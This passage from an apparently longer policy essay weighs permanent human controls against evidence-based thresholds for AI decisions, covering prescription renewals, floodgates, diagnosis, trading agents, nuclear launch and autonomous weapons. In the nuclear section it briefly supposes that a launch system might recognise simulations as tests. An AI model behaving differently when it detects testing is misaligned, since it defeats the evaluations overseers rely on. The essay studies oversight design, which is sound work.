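For the clinic, 240,000 clean renewals justify risking the $1 million loss assumed earlier. Suppose a dam operator wants software to decide when to open the floodgates. The decision comes up 100 times a year, a review costs $1,000, and reviewers again catch 80 percent of errors. Ten clean years would provide 1,000 cases and justify risking about $417,000, far less than the cost of flooding a town. The argument therefore works for decisions that are rare and disastrous, but not for common ones such as renewals.

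One objection to always requiring approval is that it holds software to a standard that people don't meet. The dam's engineers may also open the gates at the wrong time, and if they rarely catch the software's mistakes, their approval adds little safety, however much damage a mistake could do. This is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but it doesn't show that the software is safe enough to act without it. The operator could instead leave the decision to the engineers, or fit a mechanical limit on how fast the gates open.

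Another objection is that a record isn't the only kind of evidence. Engineers don't have to wait for a simple program to fail to check that it refuses doses above a maximum. If they could someday inspect a language model as thoroughly, the third premise would no longer hold. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because they only need a rule that no *record* can lift, and a better kind of evidence could still lift it.

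### Mistakes that every copy makes

Unlike a thousand doctors, who make different mistakes on different days, a thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same morning. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes are the best evidence of this danger for trading agents. The argument for a permanent control is that a single user's record, however long, can't show how the copies will behave together.

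Critics can answer that people also fail together, since thousands of doctors may follow a medical guideline that is wrong. But doctors differ in how quickly and closely they follow a guideline, so somebody may notice the harm before it reaches everyone, whereas a single update can change every copy of a model.

A more practical answer is to use several different models or update only a few copies at a time. Staggered updates should help when the update causes the mistake and the mistake shows up quickly. They don't help with a mistake that every version makes under rare conditions. Different models also fail on some of the same cases, so a regulator would have to test how often this happens before relying on a mix of models. If shared failures proved rare, or another safeguard reliably contained the damage, this argument for a permanent limit would no longer hold.

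### Somebody to hold responsible

Many people believe that a person must answer for any decision to take a life or put one at serious risk. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for the deaths they caused. If only the person who approves such an action can be responsible for it, somebody must approve each one.

Human review isn't the only way to make someone responsible for an AI system's actions, because a law can make the company that deploys the system pay for all the harm it does, whether or not anyone reviewed the action. Singapore's financial guidelines hold firms accountable for AI from other companies that they use in their services, and Utah requires companies in its pilots to insure against their systems' mistakes. Holding the company liable puts the responsibility on those who can choose a better system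 or turn it off, which a clinician approving renewals can't do.

Defenders of prior review can reply that a company can pay only what it has. A company with $5 million that causes $100 million of harm bears at most 5 percent of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but insurers would need to know what to charge. Bengio and colleagues call the methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility "still nascent". This part of the argument could stop applying as insurers gain experience.

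Money can't make up for a death, and some people want a person punished when recklessness causes one. A court could punish a manager who knowingly put a dangerous system into use. Responsibility therefore requires a named person with real power over the system, and a company can appoint one without having someone approve each action.

### A right to a human decision

A defendant might want a human judge even if software convicted fewer innocent people. He may think that a person who takes away his freedom should have to listen to him, understand what prison would mean and give reasons. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it applies however good the software's record is.

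Existing law does not always require a person to make high-stakes decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, a match from live facial recognition can't be the only basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position. Article 86 is broader and gives people a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken", as Bengio and colleagues note, but a company can provide an explanation without having a person make the decision.

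One objection is that people can waive a right. If a patient would rather have an AI renew her prescription tonight than see a doctor next week, it is odd to forbid that for her own sake. On this view, patients should be able to ask for a doctor, as they can in Utah's Doctronic pilot, but AI renewals should not be banned.

That argument is convincing when the patient has a real choice. It is less convincing if a doctor costs $150 and the AI system costs $5, because patients with little money may feel they have no choice. It also doesn't help when someone else picks the decision-maker, as when an insurer decides whether to pay for an operation. The right to a human decision is therefore strongest where an institution uses its power against a person. California's rule that only clinicians may deny care is an example.

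### Pressure to relax the rule

A company that profits from automation has a reason to ask for a lower threshold, and to ask again if the regulator refuses. Under a flexible rule, the regulator must decide again for each product, often with evidence the company collected. Under a fixed rule, the company has to persuade a legislature, in public, to change the law.

Utah's experience makes the worry plausible. By October 2026 the state had allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions, which none of its earlier agreements permitted, and each approval makes the next request look like a smaller step. The new pilot covers only acne creams and gels, so it isn't evidence that companies pushed the state into a bad decision.

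Fixed limits can come under pressure too. The AI company Anthropic didn't allow the US military to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to remove the limits from its contract. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

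Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a fixed limit under great pressure if it is willing to accept the consequences. But one company's rule can do little, because it binds only that company's models and a customer can look for another supplier. A law would bind every supplier, but in this case the government was the customer asking Anthropic to remove the limit.

A fixed rule can also benefit the people it protects from competition. If only physicians may renew prescriptions, physicians keep the fees, whether or not anyone proposed the rule for that reason. The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued in 1962 that medical licensing let doctors limit the number of their competitors.

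Rules that demand evidence also favor incumbents. A company with a thousand clinics can collect enough renewals in days, while a new company with one clinic would need years. Exposure limits are fairer to newcomers because every company's agent gets the same limit. If lawmakers reserve an act for a profession, they could at least stop that profession from deciding alone when the rule should end.

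### A diagnostic system with a tenth of doctors' errors

The main argument against permanent controls is that keeping a good system out of use also kills people. Utah's officials made this argument when they cited deaths associated with patients not taking their medicine. A regulator may be tempted to give such deaths too little weight, because the public can blame it when a system it approved harms a patient, but seldom learns who would have lived if the regulator had approved a system sooner.

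Suppose doctors misdiagnose 1,000 of 10,000 patients and a new system misdiagnoses 100. If the law reserves diagnosis to doctors who can't use the system, 900 more patients get a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor must approve each of the system's diagnoses, the result depends on how well she reviews them. Suppose she corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes but replaces 1 in 100 of its 9,900 correct diagnoses with a wrong one. That adds 99 mistakes, so 159 patients are misdiagnosed instead of 100. Her review would reduce mistakes only if she overruled fewer than about 1 in 250 of the correct diagnoses.

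At that point, a rule that ignores evidence protects the weaker performer. AI systems improve unevenly, so they may never be this much better in every domain, but a permanent rule still does harm in any domain where they do become better.

A better reply is that the total number of mistakes doesn't show how harmful they are or who is harmed. If the system's mistakes were on average more than ten times as harmful as the doctors', the system would do more harm overall. Or suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and the system misses it in 80 of them while doctors would miss it in 20. Those 200 patients are worse off as a group with the system, even though everyone else is much better off.

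Both problems are reasons for a narrower rule. The system could diagnose most patients alone and send anyone with signs of the rare disease to a doctor. A permanent ban on the system would be very hard to defend. With evidence this good, the only argument for a ban that still applies is the right to a human decision, and patients could use that right by asking for a doctor.

### A trading program that is safe until others copy it

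Suppose 1,000 investors each use a program that has a 1 in 10,000 chance on any day of suddenly selling everything. If the programs fail independently, one of them does this about every ten trading days, with little effect on the market. If all 1,000 run the same model and fail together, they all sell at once about every 40 years on average. In both cases, each investor has a 78 percent chance of ten years without a failure, so an investor's own record can't show whether the programs would fail independently or together.

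A small-scale trial could also mislead a regulator. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline rarely caused a crash with 100 DeepSeek agents but usually did with 200. If a regulator approved the agent after a trial with 100 users, the market could become dangerous once that number doubled.

This is a strong case for a permanent control, but not for human approval. A person reviewing one investor's order would see a modest sale after bad news and have little reason to stop it. A limit on how much all the copies can sell at once would help, as would an automatic freeze after a sharp fall. These controls don't depend on the program's record, and they have little downside because the program can trade freely most of the time.

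The arguments against permanent controls still affect how a permanent limit should be designed. If the regulator capped the number of copies, the first users would have a privilege that newcomers couldn't get. A limit on total sales that applies equally to every user would avoid this. The regulator could also keep a limit in place permanently but raise it as the market grew.

### Nuclear launch

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. Neither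 country seemed about to hand the decision to AI, but Sullivan called the principle "a good place to start", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

Nearly every argument for permanent controls applies to nuclear launch. The loss could be the largest that any decision has caused, and nobody could reverse it. There is also almost no record to learn from. If a launch system had correctly ignored ten real false alarms, its chance of launching at the next false alarm could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Simulations could provide thousands more cases, but no one knows whether they resemble the start of a real nuclear war, and the system might recognise them as tests.

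Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The incident shows how badly an automatic launch could go wrong. It is weaker evidence that the check had to be human, because a program could also compare two warning systems. A stronger argument for a human check is that a program's designers have to foresee which signals might be wrong.

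Somebody could still argue that an automatic system would prevent war, because an enemy would gain less from killing a country's leaders if the system could retaliate without them. But a country can protect its ability to retaliate in other ways, such as by giving several people the authority to act. The automatic system would also add a new danger, because one false alarm could start a war.

The usual drawbacks of a permanent rule are also small here. Nobody needs thousands of launch decisions a day, and requiring a human decision doesn't delay treatment, as it could in medicine. Rivals may also find a fixed rule easier to accept. If each country let AI launch missiles once the AI's error rate was low enough, each would have to trust the other's secret tests of a secret system. Checking that a person remains in control is also hard, but under a fixed rule each side at least knows what the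 other has promised.

The promise is still weaker than it sounds. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) reports that governments have not formally committed to renounce AI launch decisions. In the United States, Section 1638 of the *FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act* states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further, drafting a defence bill that would ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include a separate bill's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, the Arms Control Association reported.

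That gap matters because a person can make the final decision while depending on AI for everything he knows about the attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A president with five minutes and one AI-written assessment is in a worse position than the doctors who accepted wrong advice in experiments. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". A useful rule would require at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same AI system, and enough time for someone to check it.

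### Weapons that choose their own targets

American policy on other weapons is very different. The United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The *Defense Primer* explains that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but does not have to approve each attack.

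The weapon has to pass tests under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve it both before development and before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the officials' review if the military need is urgent. If the weapon's software changes how it operates, the weapon must be tested again. The policy is closer to a risk threshold than to a reserved act, although it sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks.

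The Senate committee's draft would put much of this into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and would create a database of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft reserves nuclear launch for humans but would allow autonomous attacks subject to testing and supervision. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon office responsible for testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which would make it harder to collect the evidence this approach depends on.

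Scale explains some of the difference between drones and nuclear weapons, since one faulty drone can't destroy a country. Autonomy is also more useful to the military in a drone, because an enemy can jam the radio link to its operator. And armies can test a drone against many realistic targets, but they can't test a system in a nuclear war. Irreversibility doesn't explain the difference, because deaths from a mistaken drone strike can't be undone either.

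But some of the arguments for permanent controls don't depend on scale. If a person has a right to a human decision before he is killed, he has it whether the weapon is a missile or a drone, and he can't waive it. American policy in effect rejects that right in war, or holds that the decision to deploy the weapon satisfies it. The argument from scale also weakens as the number of drones grows, because 10,000 drones with the same fault could kill many people at once. The Pentagon is moving towards wider use of such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for organising a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

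### Expiry dates, reviews and the burden of proof

Lawmakers have several options between a permanent rule and one that any good record can lift, such as giving the rule an expiry date. If a law reserving diagnosis to doctors ended after five years, the legislature would have to look at the evidence before renewing it. But the law might lapse because the legislature was busy or divided, even with no evidence that the systems were safe.

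Utah puts the expiry date on the permission rather than on the control. Its pilots end after at most three years, and the ordinary rules then apply again unless the state acts. The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse. The permission should expire if a lapsed control could lead to a disaster, but it makes more sense for the control to expire if the main danger is that patients go without a good system. For nuclear launch, neither kind of date seems wise, since nobody should be able to gain launch authority for software by waiting.

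A duty to review the rule avoids an accidental lapse. The law stays in force, but every few years a regulator must publish an assessment and explain why the rule should continue. For a reserved act, the regulator would have little evidence to assess, because no AI system may perform it. Illinois, for example, has no licensed AI therapists to study because it doesn't allow them. The law could permit *shadow testing*, in which a system records what it would have decided while a person makes the real decision. For diagnosis, researchers could then compare both decisions with what later happened to the patient. Shadow testing would work less well for therapy, because what the client says next depends on what the therapist has just said.

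Reviews can also become a formality, especially if the regulator faces no consequences for always giving the same answer. A burden of proof that shifts with the evidence would deal with this. At first, the company must show that its system is safe enough. Once the system passes a test that the regulator set in advance, the regulator must justify keeping the control. If it can't do so within a year, the control drops from prior review to later review.

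A modest test could be enough for the diagnostic system. If the system made 10 mistakes in 1,000 representative cases, its true error rate would probably be below 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for doctors. That would shift the burden of proof, as long as an independent body ran the test and looked separately at severe mistakes and at groups of patients who might do worse. No realistic number of cases would be enough for the floodgates, so the burden would stay with the company unless it had another kind of evidence.

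The regulator could still keep a control for reasons unrelated to error rates. It might say that people facing prison are owed a human judge, or that an insurer shouldn't automate denials that save it money. But it would have to give that reason openly and estimate the harm the rule would do. A legislature that reserved diagnosis for doctors would have to justify 900 more wrong diagnoses for every 10,000 patients.
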